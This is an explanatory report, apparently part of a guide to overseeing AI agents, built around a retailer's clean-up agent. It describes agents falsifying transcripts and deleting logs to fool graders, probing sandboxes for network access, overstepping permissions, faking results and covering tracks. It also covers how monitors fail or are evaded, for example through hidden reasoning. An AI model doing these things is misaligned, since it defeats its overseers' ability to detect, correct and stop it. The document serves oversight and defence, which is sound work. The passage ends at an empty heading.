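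A tight boundary can also lead an agent to attempt the behaviour the boundary is meant to prevent. On 8 May, one of OpenAI's agents in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that its sandbox couldn't reach. It kept looking for a solution and eventually tried, unsuccessfully, to get internet access through Artifactory. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. If the retailer blocks the postal service's website, it should also give the clean-up agent a way to mark an address as unchecked and move on to the next record.

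## Monitoring and logs that the agent cannot alter

The retailer's agent merged families with tools it needed for its job, so no sandbox or network rule would have stopped it, and someone had to notice what it was doing. The engineer could act only after an alert, and an alert can use only what a program has recorded. Without a record, people usually discover a problem through the damage it causes.

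Anthropic described such a case in a risk report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic was not logging that employee's use of AI, and staff found out only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

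### Four places to make a record

When the clean-up agent deletes record 4417, programs in four places can record something about it.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses | What the agent would need to falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The model's output, the request to delete 4417 and the reply | What the database really did | Control of the harness, or of the program that returns results to it |
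| Tool or service, here the database | The deletion, its time and the key used | Why the agent made it | Administrator access to the database |
| Host, the machine under the sandbox | Programs started and files opened | Changes inside other companies' services | A way out of the sandbox |
| Network gateway | Destination, time and amount of traffic | Anything that stays inside the sandbox | Control of the gateway, or a route around it |

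The harness keeps the most informative log, because only the harness receives both the model's requests and its explanations. But its record of what those requests did depends on what its tools report. The database's log doesn't record the agent's reasons, but it is much better evidence that record 4417 is gone, because the agent's key lets it delete customer records but gives it no control over the log.

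In July, some of OpenAI's agents tried to delete logs inside their own containers. Wijk and colleagues report that several agents correctly worked out that OpenAI kept the real record elsewhere. The retailer can also keep its record elsewhere by having every machine send log entries to a separate server as they occur. The machines need permission to add entries, but not to change or delete them, and none of the agent's keys should give access to the server's settings.

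OpenAI is now adding sensors to the host machines and setting a common minimum standard for monitoring across its research systems. The standard covers accounts and permissions, network traffic, and the software that manages the company's machines. The resulting records would still be available if an agent took over its own sandbox.

### How a chain of fingerprints reveals an edit

*Append-only storage* accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted, usually until a set retention period ends. It protects the log as long as the agent can't change the storage settings. A *hash chain* lets people detect edits but doesn't prevent them. For each entry, a program computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the entry and the previous entry's hash.

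A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. Starting from 0, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new entry's record number, and keeps the last three digits. The second entry below gives 417 × 7 + 5302 = 8221, so its fingerprint is 221. Suppose somebody then changes its record number from 5302 to 5320.

| Entry | Original log | Fingerprint | Edited log | Recomputed fingerprint |
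|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deleted record 4417 | 417 | Deleted record 4417 | 417 |
| 2 | Deleted record 5302 | 221 | Deleted record 5320 | 239 |
| 3 | Deleted record 6038 | 585 | Deleted record 6038 | 711 |

The edit also changes the fingerprint of the third entry, although its text is the same. If the old fingerprints are still in the log, anyone who recomputes them will see the mismatch. A careful intruder would replace them all, which would make the edited log consistent again. To catch this, the retailer has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint, 585, somewhere the intruder can't reach. That copy also shows if someone has deleted entries from the end, since the log without its third entry ends in 221. If the log server sends the latest fingerprint there every minute, an intruder can alter only the last minute of entries without being detected.

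It would be easy to find another set of entries that also ends in 585. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which cover every character of an entry. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint with these functions.

Checking the chain cannot reveal an entry that was false when the program wrote it. Suppose the agent deletes record 5320 but a faulty tool reports 5302. The harness logs the wrong number, and every later check succeeds because the entry hasn't changed. To find the error, someone has to compare the harness's log with the database's.

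### Two accounts of the falsified transcripts

The false entries in the transcripts from OpenAI's July incident were of this kind. Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of them, or about 7%. These entries misstate what the agent ran or what the tool returned. At least a fifth of the agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

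The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they believed would check how they had solved their tasks. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents never gave deceiving people as the purpose in their reasoning. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them remained visible in the transcripts. Many agents also wanted to remove earlier entries, but the investigators saw none succeed. They could not rule out subtler falsifications, which would be designed to be harder to find.

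OpenAI's technical report sounds more reassuring. The company observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". It also found little evidence that the models were trying to thwart human reviewers.

According to both accounts, the agents were trying to fool an automated grader. The accounts seem to conflict on whether any falsified results reached the records, since the investigators found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both could be right if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record from those transcripts. OpenAI might also mean only that no agent changed a log after the harness wrote it. Neither report settles this. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not tasked with checking its claims.

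OpenAI's statement also offers limited reassurance about the July tests, because the company's reasoning monitors were not running during them and its grader did not check how agents got their answers. A monitor that relied on the altered transcripts could have accepted a false result even though nobody had edited the log.

### When silence should raise an alarm

A monitor that has stopped working looks much like one that has found nothing wrong. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with outside contractors who were rating its models. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, traces this to a switch meant for internal testing, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges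 with the models in that period.

Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 review the conversations the company had kept. The model flagged 62 that were not part of deliberate safety tests, an average of 5.6 a month, and the company found no worrying misuse among them. If a working classifier flagged conversations at that rate and at random times, a month with no flags would occur by chance less than once in 200 months. The original classifiers may well have flagged conversations at a different rate, but an alert for an unusually low monthly count would probably have exposed the fault in weeks.

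The retailer can have its monitor send a heartbeat every minute, and have a separate machine raise an alarm after three missed heartbeats. If the monitor fails, staff will know within about four minutes, during which the agent can cause around 16 side effects. Each heartbeat should include the number of log entries the monitor has examined, so that staff can tell if it has lost its connection to the log. If the database has made 120 changes and the monitor has examined 118, it has missed two. The lease server can also refuse to renew the agent's permission until the monitor's heartbeats resume.

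Planted test cases check more of the system. The retailer could add a fictional wrong merge to the monitor's input every night and confirm that an alert reaches the on-call phone. This kind of test would have revealed Anthropic's disabled classifiers on the first day.

None of these alarms would have gone off for the unlogged agent that deleted the computing jobs, because nobody expected a signal from it. To find an agent like that, staff have to start from the resources it uses. They can list every program and key active on the machines and look for any without a matching log.

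### How much of the activity a monitor examines

Even a monitor that works perfectly will miss actions it never examines. Anthropic monitors much of its staff's AI use after the fact, and ai.rud.is lists the share of each kind of traffic it covered in the period up to mid-July. One monitor, which received only the model's response, examined every response with extended reasoning from common agent programs. A second monitor, which also received the prompt, examined a quarter of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other tool-using traffic and about 0.02% of everything else.

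Examining 0.2% of responses gives very little protection against a single harmful step. In a run of 100 model responses, the chance that the monitor examines at least one is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. It has a one in 500 chance of examining any particular response, although a later response that it examines may come with a history that includes the harmful step. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its agents, so coverage should now be better.

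A monitor's delay matters as well as its coverage. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covers more than 99.9% of their traffic and reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion. That is useful for finding patterns of misbehaviour, but for the retailer it could mean another half hour of wrong merges before anyone learns of the problem. To prevent a deletion, a monitor must examine the tool call before it runs and be able to hold it back, like the classifier that Anthropic now uses in its internal tests.

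Some harm is visible only over a longer period. Merging the records of two people at the same address looks reasonable once, but not 50 times in a row. Partly for this reason, Anthropic is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models. It reports that it caught several attacks made through customers' compromised accounts or keys only by looking across many requests. Customers who now have an agreement that Anthropic keeps none of their data would lose some privacy.

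### Agents and testers that got past monitors

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR tested how well Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could detect agents working against them. It examined whether agents using the companies' most capable internal models could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

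The report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents included faked results and attempts to cover tracks. The agents typically acted this way to finish a hard task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

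The companies' monitors caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. According to ai.rud.is, the exercise took three weeks and Anthropic has since fixed some of the weaknesses.

METR nevertheless judged that models at the time would have found this very hard, because the researcher could plan in private notes, while a model had to plan in written reasoning that a monitor could read. If monitors had read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. This is a good argument where monitors read the reasoning, but it doesn't cover agents that were unmonitored from the start and had nothing to disable, like the ones that deleted Anthropic's computing jobs.

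METR's conclusion about hiding also assumes that somebody is investigating. In July, agents attacked Hugging Face for days while nobody at OpenAI was looking for them. The report is also limited because companies could remove private information or withdraw without explanation, and METR admits leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

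Anthropic's more recent system cards report few attempts to get around controls. Monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company caught occasional attempts to get past safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic reports that these occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses and that it found no evasion of oversight. The Mythos 5.1 card gives a similar figure for that model's unwanted actions.

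Agents can produce so many responses that even a rate just under one in 10,000 means frequent incidents. If the retailer's clean-up took 2,000 responses a night, that rate would mean an incident about every five nights, though the retailer's simpler work may well provoke fewer. The figure counts only what monitors caught, so it is weak evidence about successful evasion.

Mowshowitz makes a similar objection in his commentary on the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argues that its monitoring would detect serious misbehaviour, yet it overlooked its models' break-ins at real organisations until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. The objection has force, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's usual monitors failed, because the models in those tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring that the company normally deploys. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample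 of the test transcripts afterwards.

### What catch rates measure

To measure how much a monitor misses, developers need cases where they know a model misbehaved. They usually create these by telling a model to secretly carry out a harmful side task. They then give the transcripts to the monitor and count how many it flags.

Anthropic monitored Claude Fable 5 in a sabotage test called Minimal-LinuxBench. In a summary of the model's system card, Digital Applied (2026) reports that no sabotage went undetected when the monitor could read the model's reasoning. When the model stopped narrating what it was doing, 9.2% went undetected. This suggests that the monitor relied partly on the model's own account of its actions.

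Results vary widely with the model and the test. When OpenAI prompted GPT-6 Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, according to the news site Forkast. Results from different companies can't be used to rank them, because the models, instructions and monitors all differed.

OpenAI also compared its coding monitor with reports from employees, and the monitor had flagged every interaction they reported. This test uses real misbehaviour, but *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that it proves little if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI also criticises Anthropic's figures because they count how many staged attacks the monitor flags, and later filters may discard some of those before a person sees them. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks and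 the filters then drop a third of those, people see only 60% of attacks. At Anthropic, about 50 runs a week reach human reviewers.

Artificial tests are most useful for finding weaknesses. If a staged attack gets past the monitor, the developer can fix the gap and rerun the attack. A high catch rate is harder to interpret, because testers choose the attacks and an agent with reasons to hide might choose others. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra often did, and Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests "do not provide substantial evidence" either way.

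The retailer can judge its monitor better by the share of planted wrong merges the monitor catches in drills than by a score on someone else's sabotage test.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, or a *chain of thought*, before they act. A monitor that reads it can sometimes raise an alert while an agent is still planning. In July, OpenAI's agents wrote openly in their reasoning about falsifying their transcripts and showed no sign of trying to falsify the reasoning itself, so a monitor would have found ample evidence there.

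A log only helps if somebody or something reads it. In an experiment at Anthropic, several Claude agents shared a notebook while creating training data that was meant to look harmless but make a model misbehave. One agent became uneasy that this amounted to evading safety monitoring, and wrote in the notebook that it would stop looking for new methods and only refine old ones. Other agents followed its example. Their automated scores looked normal, so people discovered the change only three days later, when somebody wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook.

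METR considered reasoning monitors promising in early 2026 because the leading models could not reason at length without writing their reasoning down. OpenAI's Astra weakens that argument. Forkast reports that it uses "recurrent depth", a design that does more of the reasoning in internal computation, which is much harder to read. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as calling the decrease substantial. Astra is also better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, scoring 60.9% on OpenAI's measure compared with 16.1% for Sol.

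This makes OpenAI's more encouraging results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Astra may behave better, or its misbehaviour may be harder to see, and the number of flags alone isn't enough to tell which. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for customers. This is worthwhile, but it cannot make up for reasoning that the model never writes down.

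Training can also make written reasoning less trustworthy. If a model is rewarded for reasoning that looks good to a grader, it may learn to write acceptable reasoning and misbehave anyway. Anthropic tries to prevent this but found that some of its training had accidentally exposed reasoning to graders. This exposure was most common for Claude Mythos Preview, at 5.1%, and that model was also noticeably better at hiding misbehaviour from monitors that read its reasoning. This is weak evidence that the exposure caused the hiding, because it comes from one model and a more capable model might hide misbehaviour better anyway. Anthropic has since added technical safeguards to prevent such accidents. It also adapted a monitor for its training environments so that training would not teach models to evade the monitor.

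An AI monitor can also be too trusting. When Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the July transcripts, it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. A monitor that does this might accept both an agent's account of what it did and its excuse for doing it.

Most businesses may also never see the original reasoning. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has shown customers summaries of the reasoning by default, to make its models harder to copy. For Fable 5, it also uses a smaller model to paraphrase much of the text between tool calls. The retailer's own monitor would therefore read a shortened version, and only the provider could monitor the full text.

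The retailer can still see everything the agent does to the database. A rule that flags any merge of two records with different first names would have caught the first merge of a husband's and wife's records, whatever the model wrote about them. But somebody has to think of that rule beforehand, while a monitor that reads the model's reasoning might catch a mistake nobody had anticipated.

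## Deciding to stop: alerts, authority and human attention

Suppose the retailer adds the rule about first names, and at 1:10 a.m. the monitor flags a merge of a husband's and a wife's records. Someone still has to order the agent to stop. The alerting system chooses whom to call based on the alert's severity. If the engineer it calls decides the alert is real, she needs both the access and the permission to stop the agent. If she has to ask a manager first, she must wake the manager and wait for an answer.

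### Settling it before the alert

Severity levels let a business make most of these choices in daylight. The retailer might use three:

| Severity | Example | Immediate response | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent keeps repeating a failed postcode lookup | The alert goes into the morning report | The agent continues |
| Medium | The agent merges two people with different first names | The harness holds further merges and emails, and the engineer gets a call | The hold lasts until morning |
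| High | The agent uses a key that nobody gave it | The key service revokes the agent's own keys, and the engineer and her manager get a call | After ten minutes, the hosting platform shuts down every clean-up run |

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents also assigns each case a category and a severity level, according to IT Brief UK. After the July incident, IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) advised companies to define when unexpected agent behaviour counts as an incident and to choose isolating actions in advance.

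The last column matters most at night, because if an agent may act unless a person objects, all its actions go ahead while the engineer is asleep. Asking too late is no better. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a request arriving after an irreversible action is only a notification.

Who may stop an agent should depend on how much disruption the stop would cause. Anyone at the retailer who sees a strange confirmation email could pause the clean-up. The engineer could revoke the agent's keys and stop all clean-up runs without asking permission. The duty manager could decide whether to halt other departments' agents, and the engineer could decide if the manager doesn't answer within ten minutes.

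People who are allowed to stop a machine don't always do it. Perez recounts an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where an escalator caught a man's clothing and trapped him. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing it. A transit employee then did, and the man died ten days later. Perez also notes that a needless stop can throw riders off balance and injure them.

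### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI published a rule that makes pausing the default response to its most severe alerts. The monitors that read its models' reasoning now feed a system that aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those staff may end the experiment themselves, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

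On 27 June, staff judged that a real problem didn't require a stop. Under the new rule, responders may continue only if the alert is a false alarm. The rule may not have applied that day, because the alert came from a network security tool, not a reasoning monitor. OpenAI is still writing severity levels that will cover both kinds of signal and specifying who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

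If a notification takes 30 minutes and the staff use all of their 30, the agents will have had an hour to act. In the retailer's case, that would mean 240 side effects. One limit is a target and the other an expectation, so meeting them depends on people and procedures.

As a technical backstop, OpenAI is planning automatic termination when a page goes unanswered for "a short period of time", which it doesn't specify. Axios quotes a broader goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

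OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but this is hard to assess without knowing when OpenAI thinks the breach began. A Hugging Face server first disclosed confidential data at 04:38 on 11 July. A page more than a day before that would have come at least five hours before an agent found the 14 users' credentials, and pausing the agents promptly could have prevented most of the attack. But the agents didn't run their own commands on a Hugging Face server until 16:07. If OpenAI counts from then, the page could have come after the agents had shared the credentials. Either way, it might have come too late for the Modal customer, because agents were already running commands in that customer's workload on 9 July.

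### Nine real alerts out of 109

A rule to pause an agent on every unresolved alert is practical only if there are few false alerts. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent jobs a day, and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor flags 90% of the harmful jobs and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

- Harmful runs flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- Harmless runs flagged: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100

The monitor raises about 109 alerts a day, of which 9 are real. With no other information, a responder should put the chance that an alert is real at about 8%. The monitor correctly clears 99.9% of harmless runs, but harmful runs are so rare that most alerts are still false. If 1,000 of the 100,000 runs were harmful, the same monitor would raise 900 real alerts and 99 false ones, so about 90% of alerts would be real.

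If each of the 109 alerts took the full half hour, resolving them would take about 55 hours of work a day, or seven people working eight-hour shifts. A company therefore can't page people about everything the monitor flags, and has to reserve the 30-minute rule for a small group of severe alerts.

An automatic stop avoids the staffing problem but halts about 11 harmless runs for every harmful one. It is worth having if, on average, stopping one harmful run prevents more damage than 11 false stops cause. The same monitor can therefore be accurate enough to pause agents but too inaccurate to terminate them. If a false stop is a pause that wastes $5 of somebody's time, stopping the harmful run has to prevent more than about $55 of damage. If a false stop is a termination that destroys $500 of work, the threshold is about $5,500.

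OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor of this milder kind. It reviews the whole course of a long session, pauses it if something looks wrong, and alerts the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often, but gives no rate of false pauses.

A second check can also remove many false alarms, but it may dismiss some real ones too. Suppose another monitor examines the 109 alerts, dismisses 95% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the real ones. About 13 alerts remain, of which 8 are real, and the company now misses two harmful runs a day instead of one.

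Anthropic accepted a tradeoff of this kind in "auto mode", a Claude Code setting in which a classifier approves actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls. A slower second check of the blocked calls cut this to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

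If 0.4% of harmless tool calls are blocked, an agent that makes 200 such calls in a session has a 55% chance of at least one false block. If every block ended the session, more than half of such sessions would fail needlessly. Auto mode therefore refuses only that action and lets the agent look for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, it stops the agent and asks the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the process.

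Refusing an action is weaker than stopping the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are built to look for another way to reach their goal after a refusal. That is helpful when a user objects only to opening a particular file, but not when the user objects to the goal itself.

The calculation also assumes that harmful runs are independent, which they were not in July. If 700 agents misbehaved together, this monitor would raise more than 700 alerts instead of the usual 109. The company could have people judge individual alerts and let a sudden surge trigger an automatic pause.

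### Who pays for a false stop

An unnecessary stop usually hurts the agent's owner immediately, while failing to stop an agent when necessary often hurts somebody else. OpenAI loses testing time if it pauses its tests over a false alarm, but when its agents ran unchecked in July, part of the harm fell on Hugging Face. Staff who answer only for their own project's schedule will tend to let agents run, even if they judge the odds correctly. Pausing by default counteracts this, because whoever wants to continue has to make the case.

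When the model provider operates the monitor, it may suspend the retailer's agent to protect itself and the retailer's customers. If the suspension is a mistake, the retailer loses a night's work, and if the agent was partway through repairing the website, the shop's customers lose out too. The provider can't easily judge this harm from outside, so the retailer should tell it in advance which agents it can pause freely and whom to call about the others.

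An engineer at the retailer whose manager scolds her for stopping an agent unnecessarily will wait longer next time. Managers can prevent this by treating any reasonable pause as part of the job and counting false stops as faults in the monitor.

Users can also respond to needless interruptions by switching the control off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.)

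### How carefully people approve

Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission requests. Most requests from a coding agent are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Measuring their attention requires checking how they respond to requests already known to be bad.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which violated the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had allowed an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copied raw invoice rows into a report, then asked to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool were permitted, so a reviewer could spot the problem only by knowing what the report contained.

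| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The same, with exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

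Better information clearly helped. The further gain from arranging the facts around the consequence could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. The session lasted about twenty minutes, and half the requests were harmful. Reviewers would probably do worse in a job where one request in a thousand is harmful.

Asking people less often doesn't reliably make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those seven. A second group saw only ten actions a model had picked out, including all seven that went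 beyond the task, and blocked 54% of the seven.

A third group set standing rules in advance and blocked only 40% of the excessive actions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved two thirds of the excessive actions. Yan added some people to this group after the random assignment had ended, and the simulation was too short for much fatigue to build up. Still, the result suggests that "ask" is less safe than it looks, because it only postpones the decision until the agent is already waiting for approval.

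People's confidence in an agent's work is a poor sign that they checked it carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect the visible tests didn't catch. They failed to fix 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. They fixed 12 of 24 defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in that last group, so the drop may be exaggerated. If alertness does fade that fast, an engineer who sees about eleven false alarms for every real one may not be alert when the real one comes.

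Experienced programmers also approve agents' actions without looking closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often did this for at least one type of action. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were only slightly less likely to do so (61%) than the rest (67%). Those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do so (70%) than those who didn't (43%). Heavier use doesn't seem to explain this gap, which remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Training that only tells staff about past incidents is therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

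*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats human attention as a limited budget that each request uses up. In its model, sending more decisions to a person improves safety at first and then reduces it. This result comes from a simulation, not from measurements of people, but it suggests that the retailer consider where a limited number of human decisions would do the most good.

### Approving everything, approving the irreversible, or watching

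The clean-up agent makes four changes a minute, two merges and two emails. The engineer could supervise it in three ways:

| | Approve every change | Approve only irreversible changes | Watch and interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in an hour | 240 decisions | 120 emails, or one batch | Following 240 changes |
| What gets through | Mistakes she approves | Wrong merges, until somebody notices | Everything before she reacts |
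| If she leaves her desk | The agent waits | Merging continues and emails wait | Nothing holds the agent back |

Requiring the engineer to approve every change would either slow the agent or provide little protection. The agent proposes a change every 15 seconds. In Hossain and colleagues' test, reviewers given short prompts took 16 seconds per request and approved more than half of the harmful ones. The engineer could almost keep up at that pace. Reviewers given the best prompts took 33 seconds per request. At that rate, the agent would run at less than half speed, and the engineer would do nothing else all night.

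Requiring approval only for irreversible actions can greatly reduce the number of requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public interface appear irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 2,000 calls a night would need 16 approvals. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of single calls, so it would miss harm that builds up over several steps. The rate would also be too low for the clean-up, where half of all changes are emails, which can't be unsent. The retailer could hold the night's emails for the engineer to approve as a batch in the morning, with a summary listing every merge of people with different first names. The wrong merges would still happen, but she could reverse them before any customer received a relative's details.

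New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. Over a similar increase in experience, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to around 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically lasting 45 seconds.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong.

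That is plausible, but few of these interruptions look like emergency stops. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came from people who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed, but only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason for intervening. Neither source reports how many harmful actions people watched and failed to stop. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone watching to react.

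The timing of checks matters as well as their number. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared checking once at the end of an 8-to-16-step task with checking along the way. Intermediate checks cut total time by 13.5% on average. They saved about 29% when the agent's error came early, but added 4.5% when it came late. An agent that misunderstands what counts as the same person will probably make that mistake early in the night, so the engineer could approve the first twenty merges before going home and rely on the monitor's automatic hold for the rest.

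## Withdrawing a model or its hardware, and what the law requires

The engineer's early checks and automatic hold protect the retailer only if somebody there has set them up and can still reach the agent. Otherwise, the model provider can stop the agent by suspending the retailer's account or withdrawing the model altogether, and a cloud company can stop it by disconnecting the servers. These measures don't need the retailer's cooperation, but they usually also halt agents that were doing nothing wrong.

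### From one account to a whole data centre

In November 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a scheme for describing such stops. Feldgoise and colleagues give each stop a *level*, an *owner* and an *action*. The level is the part of the technology where the stop takes effect, such as the network or the chips. The owner is whoever has technical control there, which may not be the company that developed the AI. The action can be narrow or broad at any level. For the retailer's agent, the scheme might look like this:

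| Level | Owner | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | Model provider | Suspend the retailer's account | Withdraw the model from all customers |
| Network | Cloud or internet company | Block one network address | Disconnect many addresses |
| Hardware | Data centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole data centre |

Broader interventions stop more harmless agents. Suppose the provider has 50,000 business customers with 20 agents each, and one of the retailer's agents is faulty. Each idle agent costs its owner $5 an hour. Suspending the retailer's account idles its 19 harmless agents, which costs about $95 an hour. Withdrawing the model idles all one million agents, which costs customers about $5 million an hour in total.

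A broad stop can still be right when nobody knows where the harmful agent is. If a criminal is using a commercial model, the provider may only have to block an account or an address. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, several broader stops may be needed, and the people who control them have to coordinate. OpenAI's responders broadened their stops in this way in July, from individual runs to a whole model family.

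Feldgoise and colleagues list questions to answer before ordering a stop: where the incident is coming from, what is the least disruptive action that would end it, who controls that action and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. For three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI did not know that the incident was coming from its own agents.

### Chips that wait for permission, and power cuts

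A stop could also be built into the hardware. In Hall's article on kill switches, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggests chips that work only while they receive a regular signal from an authority, perhaps once a minute. If the authority stopped sending the signal, the chips would stop within a minute, whatever program they were running.

That is also the main drawback, because withholding the signal stops a hospital's scheduling agent on the same processor along with the retailer's faulty clean-up. A fault at the authority could halt every chip that depends on it, and older chips without the feature would keep running. Nitzberg presents the signal as a possibility and calls the AI kill switch in general "more of an aspiration than a reality".

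Cutting the power is simple for whoever owns the servers but much harder for a government. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do it both quickly and lawfully. They consider a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify, the case where a power cut would be most useful. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court.

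Even with a court order, disconnecting a data centre from the grid may not turn it off. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Officials might also struggle to find the agent. Colgan and colleagues therefore consider the grid a weak backstop at best.

### Copies that no provider controls

A provider's methods of stopping a model work only when customers use the model through the provider. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can download them and run the model without the developer. The developer then has no account to suspend, and deleting its own copy doesn't affect the others. Stolen weights create the same problem, and the developer may not know the copy exists. OpenAI had good reason to lock away its research model's weights in July, since none of its later shutdowns could have stopped a stolen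 copy.

Other owners can still act. If the retailer ran its clean-up on a downloaded model, the engineer could shut down the server, revoke the database key and clear the mail queue as before, and would lose only the option of phoning the provider. The problem is worse when the person running the copy doesn't want to stop it. Potential victims can then close off their own systems, as Hugging Face did, while someone tries to find the server and whoever controls it.

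### The June 2026 withdrawal

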